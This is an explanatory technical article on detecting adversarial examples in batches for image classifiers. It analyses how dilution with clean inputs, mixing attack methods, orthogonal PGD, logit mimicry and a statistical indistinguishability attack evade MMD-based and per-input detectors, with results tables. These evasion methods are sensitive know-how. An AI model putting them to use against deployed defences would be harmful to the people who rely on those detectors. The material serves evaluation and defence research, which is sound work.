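| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

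USAD's advantage is largest in small batches. At 30 inputs, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are nearly as powerful. Both still rely on MMD, but a better combination of kernels closes most of the gap, which weakens the claim that MMD itself is the obstacle. All of these tests lose power when some inputs in the batch are clean, and USAD also loses some power in small batches when an attacker optimises against it.

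The exact margins by which USAD beats the older tests are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues limited the multi-kernel tests to two components each, to match the two statistics in USAD. Their results for the older tests also vary between experiments with nominally the same settings. For PGD at 4/255 and batches of 50, SAMMD's power is 83% in one experiment and 56% in another, and MMD-FUSE's is 100% in one and 91% in another. USAD's power is 100% in every case. The comparison omits a 2025 detector by Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues, which also applies MMD to a classifier's internal features.

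### Weaker attacks and other classifiers

A budget of 4/255 is fairly favourable to the defender, because the power of USAD falls sharply when the attacker makes smaller changes, even with batches of 50. The next table covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BIM is an iterative attack like PGD, but it starts from the original image instead of a random point.

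| Attack method | CIFAR-10, budget 1/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 | ImageNet-1K, budget 1/255 | ImageNet-1K, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| BIM | 22% | 99% | 20% | 63% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 85% | 64% | 98% |
| FGSM | 81% | 84% | 14% | 31% |
| PGD | 66% | 93% | 22% | 81% |

At 4/255, every figure is at least 96%. At 1/255, an attacker who uses BIM evades the test in about four out of five batches on either dataset. SAMMD does worse at this budget, with a power between 5% and 19%, and it flags FGSM batches on ImageNet-1K no more often than clean ones. The hardest attack method to detect varies by dataset. At 1/255, FGSM is the easiest of the five to catch on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet-1K.

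Detection also depends on the classifier. The figures for batches of ten come from ResNet-18, a fairly small image network on which the variance discrepancy is sufficient by itself. On WideResNet-28, a wider network, the variance discrepancy's power against PGD at 4/255 drops to 32%, even with batches of 50. In the same test, the covariance discrepancy reaches 94% and USAD reaches 96%. A defender who tested only ResNet-18 might have concluded that the covariance discrepancy was unnecessary.

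However, adding more statistics does not always help. When Zhou and colleagues added MMD to USAD as a third component, the test's power against PGD at 1/255 fell from 77% to 61%. MMD contributed little information about such a weak attack and added noise to the combined result.

Attacks that change only a few pixels were the hardest for Grosse and colleagues to detect. USAD detected nearly all batches of 50 from an attack that altered between 10 and 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. This result is consistent with the argument for semantic features, because an attack that leaves most pixels unchanged must still change the features enough to change the label. But the two experiments used different images and attacks, and Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the decision-tree attack.

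USAD's extra power requires more computation. On CIFAR-10, with a batch and a reference set of 50 inputs each, USAD takes 0.13 seconds per test and SAMMD takes 0.02. On ImageNet-1K, the times are 0.77 and 0.10 seconds. The noisy copies account for nearly all of USAD's time, and a defender can halve their number with little loss of power.

A sensitive test may also flag harmless changes. Zhou and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean photographs in the same ten classes. With batches of 50, the covariance discrepancy flagged 7.8% of the clean batches and the variance discrepancy flagged 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. They then raised the thresholds until each statistic flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. Both still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. A defender who can collect examples of ordinary variation in the traffic can therefore reduce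 false alarms and still detect nearly all batches from an attack of that strength. Zhou and colleagues did not run this check on weaker attacks, which the test has less power to detect.

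## Why does mixing attack methods or adding clean inputs weaken the test?

MMD compares the average of a batch with the average of clean data. Clean inputs pull the batch's average back towards the clean one, and two attack methods that shift it in different directions partly offset each other. Either way, the test has a smaller difference to detect. When clean inputs make up 60% of a batch of 50, the SAMMD test (Gao et al., 2021) detects about 20% of batches instead of 83%.

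### The two strategies tested in 2017

Grosse and colleagues tried both strategies they count as adaptive. One hides a few adversarial examples among many clean inputs, and the other fills the batch with examples from more than one attack method. They recorded how often the test accepted the batch as clean for different batch sizes and proportions of clean inputs.

The test became less reliable as the share of clean inputs in a batch rose, but recovered when the batch was larger. Mixing attack methods also reduced detection, especially when one of the methods was hard to detect by itself. For example, the test had already missed the attack on decision trees on MNIST with 500 adversarial examples, and adding examples from this attack to a batch made the whole batch harder to flag.

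The experiments measure only what an attacker gains by choosing what goes into the batch, because neither strategy adjusts any example to lower the MMD. Some of the mixtures are also unrealistic as attacks on a single system, because the decision-tree examples fool a decision tree but may not fool the neural network that FGSM targets.

### How the shifts add up

No cited paper sets out the next steps for several attack methods, but they follow from the definition of MMD. Let μ be the average of clean data in the kernel's feature space. If every input came from attack method i, the average would move to μ + dᵢ. The shift dᵢ has a length, which is the method's MMD from clean data, and a direction. If each method i fills a share wᵢ of the batch and clean inputs fill the rest, the average moves to μ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, so

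MMD² = ‖w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …‖²

Clean inputs add nothing to this sum, but they reduce the shares of everything else. With two attack methods whose shifts are at an angle θ to each other, the formula becomes

MMD² = w₁²‖d₁‖² + w₂²‖d₂‖² + 2w₁w₂‖d₁‖‖d₂‖ cos θ

The next table applies it to shifts of equal length. The right-hand column compares each batch with one that contains a single attack method and no clean inputs.

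| Contents of the batch | MMD² that remains |
|---|---|
| Half one method, half clean | 25% |
| Half each of two methods, same direction | 100% |
| Half each of two methods, at right angles | 50% |
| Half each of two methods, 120° apart | 25% |
| Half each of two methods, opposite directions | 0% |

When half the batch is clean, the average shift is half as long, so its square is a quarter as large. When the batch is split evenly between two attack methods that cause equally long shifts, the result depends on the directions of those shifts. If they are at right angles, each method contributes a quarter of the original squared shift, for a total of half, and if they are opposite, they cancel completely.

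Mixing two attack methods whose shifts are 120° apart hides the attack as well as making half the batch clean, but keeps every input adversarial. Grosse and colleagues did not measure the angles between methods, so it is unclear whether common methods differ this much in direction. At least part of their result does not depend on cancellation, because the decision-tree examples were no further from the training data than clean test images were. Their shift was therefore close to zero, and they diluted the batch much as clean inputs would.

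### When a mixture beats the least detectable method

An attacker could also use the least detectable method for every input. For a batch with no clean inputs, the triangle inequality gives

‖w₁d₁ + w₂d₂‖ ≤ w₁‖d₁‖ + w₂‖d₂‖

The MMD of the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the two methods' MMDs. But that average is higher than the MMD of the less detectable method, so the inequality alone gives the attacker no reason to mix. If both shifts point the same way, mixing merely dilutes the more visible method with the less visible one. This is still useful to an attacker who needs the more visible method for some inputs, perhaps because the other one fails on them. (Trying several methods on each input has a separate benefit, since the attacker can keep whichever one works.)

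To beat the less detectable method, the attacker needs shifts that point in sufficiently different directions. Suppose method 1 has the shorter shift. Replacing a few of its examples with examples from method 2 lowers the MMD only if

cos θ < ‖d₁‖ / ‖d₂‖

If the shifts are equally long, any difference in direction helps. If the second shift is three times as long as the first, the difference helps only when the angle between them is more than about 70°.

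The proportions of the mix also matter. If methods 1 and 2 produce shifts at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3, using method 1 alone gives an MMD² of 1. Giving method 2 a 10% share lowers it slightly, to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. An equal split raises it to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, which would make the attacker much easier to detect than if they used only method 1.

### How much do clean inputs hide?

Let c now stand for the clean share of the batch. (In the earlier power formula, c was a constant that set the threshold.) With one attack method, the clean inputs reduce MMD² to (1 − c)² times its original value. The random variation of the estimate on clean batches is proportional to 1/m. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to m(1 − c)², which gives a rough rule:

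If a share c of a batch of m inputs is clean, the batch is about as easy to detect as a fully adversarial batch of m(1 − c)² inputs.

A half-clean batch of 50 acts like 12.5 adversarial inputs, even though it contains 25. The defender would do better without the clean inputs, because they pull the batch average back towards the average for clean inputs. Zhou and colleagues derive the same relationship for the two statistics in their detector, USAD, where halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size.

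Their measurements of SAMMD provide a check. They filled batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images with different proportions of clean inputs and ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 4/255. The predictions below come from SAMMD's power on smaller, fully adversarial batches, interpolated linearly between the measured sizes. For fewer than ten inputs, the interpolation runs down to the false-positive rate of 5%.

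| Clean share | Equivalent batch size | Predicted power | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 32 | 67% | 62% |
| 40% | 18 | 45% | 34% |
| 60% | 8 | about 24% | 20% |
| 80% | 2 | about 10% | 5% |

The rule correctly predicts the general decline but overestimates the test's power at every clean share above zero. The largest error is about ten percentage points, at 40% clean. At 80% clean, SAMMD has practically no power, since it flags 5% of these batches and 4% of completely clean ones.

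The rule is less accurate for some other tests. When 40% of the inputs are clean, it predicts a power of 93% for MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, but the measured power is 81%. For USAD's covariance discrepancy, which measures how features respond to noise, it predicts 76% and the measured power is 36%. The rule relies on a large-sample approximation, but the equivalent batches have only eight or 18 inputs. A defender who uses it to choose a batch size should therefore leave a wide margin.

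The full results show how differently the tests respond to dilution:

| Test | 0% clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 83% | 62% | 34% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| MMD-FUSE | 91% | 68% | 33% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| MMD-DUAL | 100% | 99% | 81% | 27% | 7% | 4% |
| MMDAgg | 100% | 100% | 99% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 100% | 95% | 36% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
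| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 6% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |

The last column gives the false-positive rate, since those batches contain no adversarial inputs. Four tests (MMD-DUAL, MMDAgg, the variance discrepancy and USAD) have 100% power when the whole batch is adversarial and at least 99% when 20% of it is clean, but their power ranges from 27% to 100% when 60% is clean. A defender who compared them only on fully adversarial batches would have no basis for choosing between them.

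The variance discrepancy stays powerful longest as the clean share rises because it detects every fully adversarial batch of ten from this attack, so a batch of 50 contains far more evidence than detection requires. By the rule, a batch of 50 that is 55% clean is still as detectable as a fully adversarial batch of ten. This agrees with the table, where the variance discrepancy barely weakens until the clean share exceeds 60%.

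### A few adversarial inputs in a large batch

A larger batch helps the defender if the adversarial share stays the same, but not if the attacker sends a fixed number of adversarial inputs. If k inputs in a batch of m are adversarial, the rule's equivalent batch size is k²/m, which falls as m grows.

Zhou and colleagues tested low adversarial shares with a larger PGD budget, 8/255, and a reference set of 100 clean inputs. Four of their batches contain exactly ten adversarial examples:

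| Batch size | Adversarial share | USAD's power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 84% |
| 200 | 5% | 32% |
| 500 | 2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7% |

The same ten adversarial examples are easy to detect at first but become almost undetectable as more clean inputs join them in the batch. A defender who waits for a bigger batch can therefore miss the attack, unless the attacker keeps sending adversarial inputs at the same rate.

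At a constant share of 10%, USAD's power rose with the batch size, from 65% at 50 inputs to 96% at 1,000. The gain is modest for twenty times as much traffic, partly because the fixed reference set limits the effective sample size, which rises only from 33 to 91. USAD detected a batch of 1,000 with 50 adversarial inputs only 40% of the time, compared with 65% for a batch of 50 with five. This agrees with the quadratic rule once the effective sample size replaces m, because halving the share to 5% reduces power more than the larger batch increases it.

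The MMD tests performed poorly at these shares of adversarial inputs. With 10% adversarial inputs in batches of 1,000, MMD-DUAL flagged 58% of batches, while SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE flagged at most 6%. An attacker facing one of those three could make 100 of every 1,000 inputs adversarial with hardly any added risk of an alarm.

An attacker who hides from USAD is more likely to trigger an alarm the more batches they submit. USAD raises an alarm 15% of the time when a batch of 50 contains two adversarial examples. If the batches are independent, ten of them have about an 80% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Ten clean batches would have about a 40% chance, given a false-positive rate of 5%. A defender who counts alarms for each source could gradually tell attackers from clean sources, but the attacker would have submitted many adversarial examples by then.

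A per-input detector avoids dilution because other inputs do not affect its decision. Grosse and colleagues give this as the main motivation for their outlier class. But when attacks are rare, most of the detector's alarms can be false. Zhou and colleagues point out that if 1% of 1,000 inputs are adversarial, a false-positive rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

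The defender may be able to undo some of the dilution by choosing which inputs to test together. Suppose 50 of 500 inputs are adversarial and the classifier gives them all the same wrong label, while the 450 clean inputs are spread evenly over ten classes. Testing only the inputs with that label leaves 50 adversarial and 45 clean ones. The equivalent batch size rises from 50²/500 = 5 to 50²/95, or about 26. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and an attacker who spread the wrong labels over all ten classes would remove the advantage. Still, the possible gain is a second reason to try the class-by-class test, which Grosse and colleagues introduced to reduce the batch size for undiluted attacks.

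Measuring accuracy over a mixed batch can obscure how little a defence contributes. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a defence based on distributional discrepancy to classifiers already trained to resist adversarial examples. With the defence added to one such classifier and batches of 25, accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 45.8% when every input was adversarial and 72.8% when only 10% were. Without it, the figures were 44.1% and 71.9%. Nearly all of the rise in accuracy at the lower share comes from the clean inputs, which are easier to classify.

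### The spread that mixing leaves behind

A defender can reply that mixing attack methods increases the batch's spread even when their effects on the average cancel. If a batch contains two groups on opposite sides of the clean average, its own average may match the clean one, but its members are further apart.

The variance discrepancy compares this spread. As before, V is 1 minus the average similarity between two different inputs. For a batch with an adversarial share η, Zhou and colleagues show that

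V(batch) = (1 − η) V(clean) + η V(attack) + η(1 − η) MMD²

MMD² is the distance between clean inputs and the undiluted attack. The first two terms together give the average spread within the groups, and the third is the spread added by the distance between them.

The same algebra extends to several attack methods, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on. The extra spread is then

w₁‖d₁‖² + w₂‖d₂‖² + … − ‖w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …‖²

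The term after the minus sign is the MMD² of the mixed batch, so the extra spread equals the amount by which mixing lowers the MMD² below the average for the separate methods. With two opposite shifts of equal length, the MMD² of the batch is zero and the extra spread is ‖d‖², the MMD² that each method has on its own.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, extra spread is harder to detect than a shift of the same size when both are small. The random variation in V shrinks as 1/√m, whereas the variation in MMD² on clean data shrinks as 1/m, so if the signal halves, a variance test needs about four times as many inputs and an MMD test only about twice as many. The variance discrepancy's strong results against diluted PGD are probably due more to the spread among the PGD examples themselves, which is clearly higher than among clean inputs. Second, the experiment mixed PGD only with clean inputs,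 so it does not show how well the statistic detects attack methods that cancel each other.

The attacker might also cluster each group more tightly to offset the distance between the groups. Suppose clean inputs have a V of 0.30, half the batch is adversarial, and the MMD² between the two halves is 0.04. The distance between the halves adds 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 to the spread. If the adversarial half has a V of 0.28, the average within the groups is 0.29 and the total is 0.30, the same as for clean data. The variance discrepancy is then zero, but the MMD² between the batch and clean data is still 0.01.

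Complete cancellation would defeat both statistics. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a mixture with an MMD of exactly zero also has the same variance as clean data. For example, one attack might give photographs of cats the features of typical dogs, while another gives photographs of dogs the features of typical cats. Each attack alone changes the balance between the two kinds of features, but mixing equal numbers of both restores it. No test that uses only the distribution of these features could then detect the batch. The covariance discrepancy might, because it measures how the features change when the defender adds noise to the photographs. Complete cancellation is also hard to achieve, since the altered photographs would have to match the whole distribution of clean features and not only its average.

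### Why the single statistic beat the combined test

USAD combines the variance and covariance discrepancies, but when 80% of the inputs in each batch were clean, it caught 35% of batches, while the variance discrepancy alone caught 78%. The covariance discrepancy flagged 7% of these batches, hardly more than the 6% it flagged among clean batches, so it contributed mostly noise. USAD sets its weights using only clean data, so it can't give more weight to whichever statistic responds to the current attack.

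Dropping the covariance discrepancy would be a mistake if the attacker optimises against the test. When all 50 inputs in a batch were adversarial, the variance discrepancy alone caught 61% of such an attacker's batches, while USAD caught all of them. The better choice depends on whether the defender expects attackers to hide among clean inputs or to optimise their inputs against the test. A defender who expects both could run USAD and the variance test separately, each with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. This would keep the combined rate at or below 5%, but each test would lose some power.

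After an alarm on a mixed batch, the defender still has to find the adversarial inputs. Zhou and colleagues show that each of their statistics is a sum of contributions from the individual inputs, so the defender can rank the inputs and inspect the largest contributors first. For the variance discrepancy, when the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the largest contributors are the inputs least similar to the rest of the batch. The control over false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole, so the ranking has no guarantee, and a clean but unusual photograph could rank above an adversarial one.

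## Can one input fool the classifier and the detector at once?

An attacker who knows both layers of a defence can usually craft a single input that the classifier mislabels and a per-input detector accepts. When researchers tried this in 2021 on four detectors not known to have been broken, between 83% and 100% of the altered images fooled both the classifier and the detector. A batch detector is harder to evade because the attacker has to make a whole group of inputs resemble clean data. But an attack from 2022 does this well enough that SAMMD, the MMD test on a classifier's internal features, needed 2,000 adversarial inputs to detect it 78% of the time.

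### Putting both aims into one objective

A joint attack searches within the perturbation budget for an input x′ that minimises

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is the classifier's loss for the wrong label t, which is low when the classifier outputs t. The detector's score, g, is positive when the detector flags the input and negative when it accepts it. The weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts relative to fooling the classifier. If λ is too small, the result fools the classifier but is flagged, and if λ is too large, it gets past the detector but is still classified correctly.

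In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found a way to merge the two programs by treating the detector as an extra class. Before a neural network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Carlini and Wagner built a combined classifier that keeps all the original logits and adds one for the class "adversarial":

extra logit = (D(x) + 1) × the highest original logit

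D(x) is the detector's raw output, which is positive for inputs it flags. Suppose the highest logit is 8, for "dog". If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the combined classifier outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4 and "dog" wins. This works only if the highest logit is positive. The attacker can run an ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier, and any input that receives the target label t has fooled both programs.

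The Carlini–Wagner loss suits this construction because it compares the target's logit with the highest other logit. At first, the highest other logit usually belongs to the correct class, so the attack works against the classifier. Once the target has the highest logit among the ordinary classes, only the "adversarial" logit can still exceed it, so the attack works against the detector. The outlier class of Grosse and colleagues is already an extra class, so Carlini and Wagner could attack it without this construction.

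### When the two aims conflict

An attack that adds the two losses together can fail even when an input that fools both the classifier and the detector exists. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls the main problem perturbation waste, where the attack uses its perturbation budget to push one score much further than necessary while the other still falls short.

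As an invented example of how this happens, suppose the attacker can reach three images within the budget. The classifier score is negative when the classifier outputs the wrong label, and the detector score is negative when the detector accepts the image.

| Image | Classifier score | Detector score | Sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −5 | −4 |

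Only B fools both programs, but it has the worst sum of the three. Its sum is better than A's only if λ is above 3, and better than C's only if λ is below 1/3, so no weight gives B the best sum. Even when a suitable weight exists, the attacker doesn't know it in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the best weight may change during the search, so a value that works near the end could steer the search in the wrong direction at the start.

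Two proposed versions of PGD need no weight. One of them, Selective PGD, checks the current image before each step. If the classifier does not yet output the target label, the step follows only the classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it follows only the detector's gradient.

Selective PGD can still go back and forth, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. Each step against the classifier then raises the detector's score, and the next step undoes the progress. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part of each step. Let a be the direction that helps most against the classifier and b the direction that helps most against the detector. When the classifier is the current target, the attack moves along

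a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b

Suppose an input has only two features, with a = (3, 4) and b = (0, −1). Moving along a would also move 4 units against b. The formula removes that movement and leaves (3, 0), which still makes progress against the classifier and, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score unchanged. (The paper's text describes this step, but its printed formula swaps the two gradients in the projection.) If the two directions were exactly opposite, nothing would remain, but that is unlikely for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features.

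The next table gives the joint success rate against each detector, meaning the share of images that both received a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped the detector. The L-infinity budget is 0.01 and the false-positive rate is 5%.

| Detector | Sign of an attack | Original evaluation | Selective PGD | Orthogonal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (2020) | Internal patterns that the defender planted during training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
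| Dense Layer Analysis (2020) | Unusual activity inside the network | At most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (2021) | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| SPAM steganalysis (2019) | Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 99% |

At a budget of 0.031, a common choice for CIFAR-10, every attack in the table that Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Neither version is always better at the smaller budget. An evaluator who ran only orthogonal PGD on Dense Layer Analysis would have measured a 37% success rate and missed an attack that succeeds 83% of the time. They warn against applying their method to new defences without adapting it.

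These attackers had not designed the defences. They sent their adversarial examples to the designers of the Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis detectors, who confirmed that the examples worked. The steganalysis result is less direct, because the attackers rebuilt that detector themselves and replaced its decision stage with a small neural network that has usable gradients.

Later researchers have used orthogonal PGD to motivate stronger detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a contest in which the attacker alters images to raise the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters to lower it. Neither side can find an exact solution, so the training uses attacks such as PGD to approximate one. An earlier attempt to retrain a detector this way, on a different defence, had produced poor results.

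### Imitating clean logits

That defence was a statistical test that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019. The test adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, so the noise partly undoes the attack and the logit of the true class rises. The test flags an image if any other class's logit rises relative to the predicted class's logit by more than is normal for clean images. Roth et al. reported that the test caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

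Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, argued that this fragility is a by-product of common attack methods and that an attacker can remove it. Their logit mimicry attack has three steps:

1. For each class, average the logits of clean images that the classifier assigns to it. Do the same for noisy copies of those images.
2. Choose a wrong class as the target.
3. Use PGD to alter the image until its logits are close to the target's clean average and the logits of its noisy copies are close to the target's noisy average.

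The second and third steps help fool both the classifier and the detector, since an image with the typical logits of a "cat" is labelled "cat" and also appears normal under the statistical test. The loss weights the logits of the noisy copies three times as heavily as those of the image without added noise.

With a budget of about 3% of the pixel range, more than 99% of the images fooled the classifier. The test flagged at most 2.2% of them at any of four noise levels, compared with 5% of clean images. At one of those noise levels, it caught 99.9% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples and 49% of examples from an adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues had themselves suggested, which averages the classifier's loss over noisy copies. That attack keeps the wrong label stable under noise, but it does not make the logits look normal.

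Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by replacing the fixed test with a small neural network, which takes an image's logits, with and without noise, and classifies the image as adversarial or not. After training on mimicry examples, this detector caught 62.7% of new ones at a false-positive rate of 5%. But when the attacker added the detector's loss to the mimicry loss, the detection rate fell to 1.7%, and every image still fooled the classifier.

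Finally, Hosseini and colleagues attacked the detector and trained it on the results, repeating this cycle 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of examples aimed at it. Each round of training taught it to recognise earlier attacks but left it vulnerable to new ones. They conclude that no detector can rely on the statistics of logits. Their evidence is narrower, because they trained one small detector design for one classifier, with 1,000 adversarial examples per round. A larger detector or longer training might have done better.

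The evidence that the original test fails is stronger, because other outsiders also got past it. Kaya and colleagues cite a separate attack on the test from 2020, and their own attack weakened it further without being adapted to it.

### Making a whole batch resemble clean data

Kaya and colleagues designed their attack on batch detectors, the statistical indistinguishability attack, at Amazon Web Services and the University of Maryland. It optimises the whole group of inputs by minimising

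γ · (sum over layers i of MMDᵢ(guide set, altered group)) + sum over inputs j of L(xⱼ + Δⱼ, Tⱼ)

where Δⱼ is the change to input j and Tⱼ is its chosen wrong label. The second part is the usual classification loss. The first part measures how far the altered group is from clean inputs at each layer of the network, and γ does the same job as λ in the earlier formula.

MMD rises if the altered images are unlike clean ones, and also if they are too similar to one another. The attacker therefore can't lower it by moving every image towards one typical clean image. The images have to spread out as clean ones do. The best change for one image depends on where the others are, so the attack alters 250 images together.

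The attack imitates a sample of clean images, called the guide set, whose class labels match the ones the attacker wants. If 30 images in the group are meant to be classified as "horse", for example, the classifier labels a corresponding share of the guide set "horse". The defender's reference set has the same kind of balance in these experiments, so the test can't flag the group merely because one class is unusually common. The attack takes 200 PGD steps within an L-infinity budget of 0.03.

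Kaya and colleagues first applied the attack only to the layer that SAMMD examines, which feeds the classifier's output. SAMMD had flagged every batch of 30 ordinary PGD examples, but it flagged only 1% of batches of 100 examples from this attack. But an MMD test on other layers flagged between 80% and 100% of the same batches at almost every layer up to the fourteenth of 17. When they attacked the fifth layer, detection at that layer fell to 3%, while a test at the fourteenth still flagged every batch.

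The layers give different results because the network represents an image differently at each one. Kaya and colleagues measured how far photographs of ships lay from photographs of horses at different layers. The distance rankings at the second and fifth layers had a correlation of 0.77, but those at the second and fourteenth had a correlation of only 0.16. A photograph of a ship that is close to a particular photograph of a horse at one layer may therefore be far from it at another.

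The full attack covers all the layers with equal weights. On a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, 97% of the altered images fooled the classifier, and neither SAMMD nor any single-layer test flagged more than 3% of batches of 100 images. The results were similar for two other network designs and for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. No single-layer test flagged more than 9% of batches at any size up to 300. SAMMD flagged at most 28%, with batches of 300 on one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

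The attack takes little compute. Crafting 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-50 took ten minutes on one graphics card, compared with a minute and a half for ordinary PGD with a quarter as many steps.

### How the weight and the batch size affect the result

Raising γ makes the group harder to detect but leaves less of the budget for changing labels. The last column of the next table uses the measured figures to estimate the share of all attacked images that fool the classifier and arrive in an unflagged batch. The estimate assumes that flagged and unflagged batches have the same success rate.

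| Weight γ | Images that fool the classifier | Batches of 300 that SAMMD flags | Fooled and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% | 91% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% | 58% |

The middle setting is best for the attacker by this measure. An attacker for whom even one alarm would be a serious problem might still prefer the highest weight, even though the classifier would still label many images correctly.

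The defender can recover some statistical power by waiting for more data. With 2,000 adversarial examples, half to tune its kernel and half to test, SAMMD detected 78% of batches, with a false-positive rate of 4%. The altered images therefore differ from clean ones, but by very little. The best single-layer test detected only 27% with 1,000 examples, and it flagged about 8% of clean batches. Kaya and colleagues doubt that a real defender would have so many adversarial examples to test, and by then the attacker would have fooled the classifier well over a thousand times. Clean inputs from other users would make the small difference even harder to detect.

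The same images also evaded per-input detectors, although the attack's objective includes no term for them. Kaya and colleagues tested four and measured the false-positive rate at which each catches 95% of adversarial examples, which would be 95% for random guessing.

| Per-input detector | Ordinary PGD | Statistical indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Density artifacts | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
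| The odds are odd (Roth and colleagues) | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

The last result is weak evidence about the attack, because JTLA, which compares an input with its nearest clean neighbours at several layers, already performed poorly against PGD. The first two results are more informative. The attack gives an input features that are typical of clean data, which is what both detectors check for.

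In another experiment, Kaya and colleagues dropped the classification loss and kept only the MMD part. They altered photographs of Boeing 747s to match the features of Boeing 737s. Before the alteration, a test always detected the switch between aircraft with 100 photographs from each group, but afterwards it never did, even with 300. Small changes to the pixels can therefore hide a difference in content as well as the traces of an attack.

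### Why SAMMD had seemed secure

A year before this attack, Gao and colleagues reported that SAMMD withstands an attacker who knows about it. Their main argument was that SAMMD tunes its kernel on part of the incoming batch, so the final kernel does not exist when the attacker crafts the inputs. The attacker can target only a version with fixed parameters.

Gao and colleagues tested whether one input could fool both the classifier and their own detector, SAMMD, using a joint PGD attack. The attack raised the classifier's loss while reducing the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation, which SAMMD maximises when it tunes the kernel. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected them. They concluded that attacking the test also weakens the attack on the classifier.

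The later results contradict the first claim and qualify the second. Kaya and colleagues tested SAMMD with its tuning switched on, and it flagged only 6% of batches of 300 images, while 97% of the images fooled the classifier. Tuning can only magnify a difference that exists in the data. If the attacker has removed most of the difference, the defender needs many examples to find what is left, and tuning uses half of them.

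The two aims do conflict, but much less than the 61% suggests. At the highest weight in the table above, the attack by Kaya and colleagues fooled the classifier about as often (58%), and SAMMD almost never flagged its batches. The attack by Gao and colleagues lost a similar amount of attack success and did not evade the test. The two experiments used different networks and batch sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the earlier attack was weak.

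### USAD's test against its own designers

USAD, the 2026 detector that combines a measure of feature spread with a measure of instability under noise, did better when its designers, Zhou and colleagues, tested it against an adaptive attack. They used PGD to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's statistic at the same time, targeting each component statistic separately and then the combination. The next table gives the power of each test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

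| Statistic under attack | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 40 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 19% | 33% | 42% | 55% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 39% | 71% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| USAD | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With batches of ten, the variance discrepancy lost about four fifths of the power it has against ordinary PGD, while the covariance discrepancy lost only a fifth. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attacker can easily restore a normal spread but has more difficulty making an image stable under noise while keeping its wrong label.

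The logit mimicry attack gives a reason to doubt the second half of that explanation. Hosseini and colleagues found that their adversarial images were nearly as stable under noise as clean ones. However, they had about twice the budget and measured logits, whereas USAD measures the features before the logits. An attack that imitated the noisy features of clean images might lower USAD's power further.

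The joint attack on USAD could also be improved. It adds the classifier's loss for every input to a single value of the statistic, which has a fixed weight of 1. The best weight depends on the scale of the statistic, and in the experiments with γ, a weight of 1 produced the most detectable batches. The attack does not use class-matched guide sets and appears to take only five steps.

Feng Liu co-wrote both the SAMMD and USAD papers, and each defence's designers also designed the adaptive attack against it. SAMMD appeared secure until outsiders attacked it. USAD's 82% with batches of ten is therefore best read as its power against one particular attack, and a more determined attacker may well lower it.

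## What does an attacker gain by trying several methods on each input?

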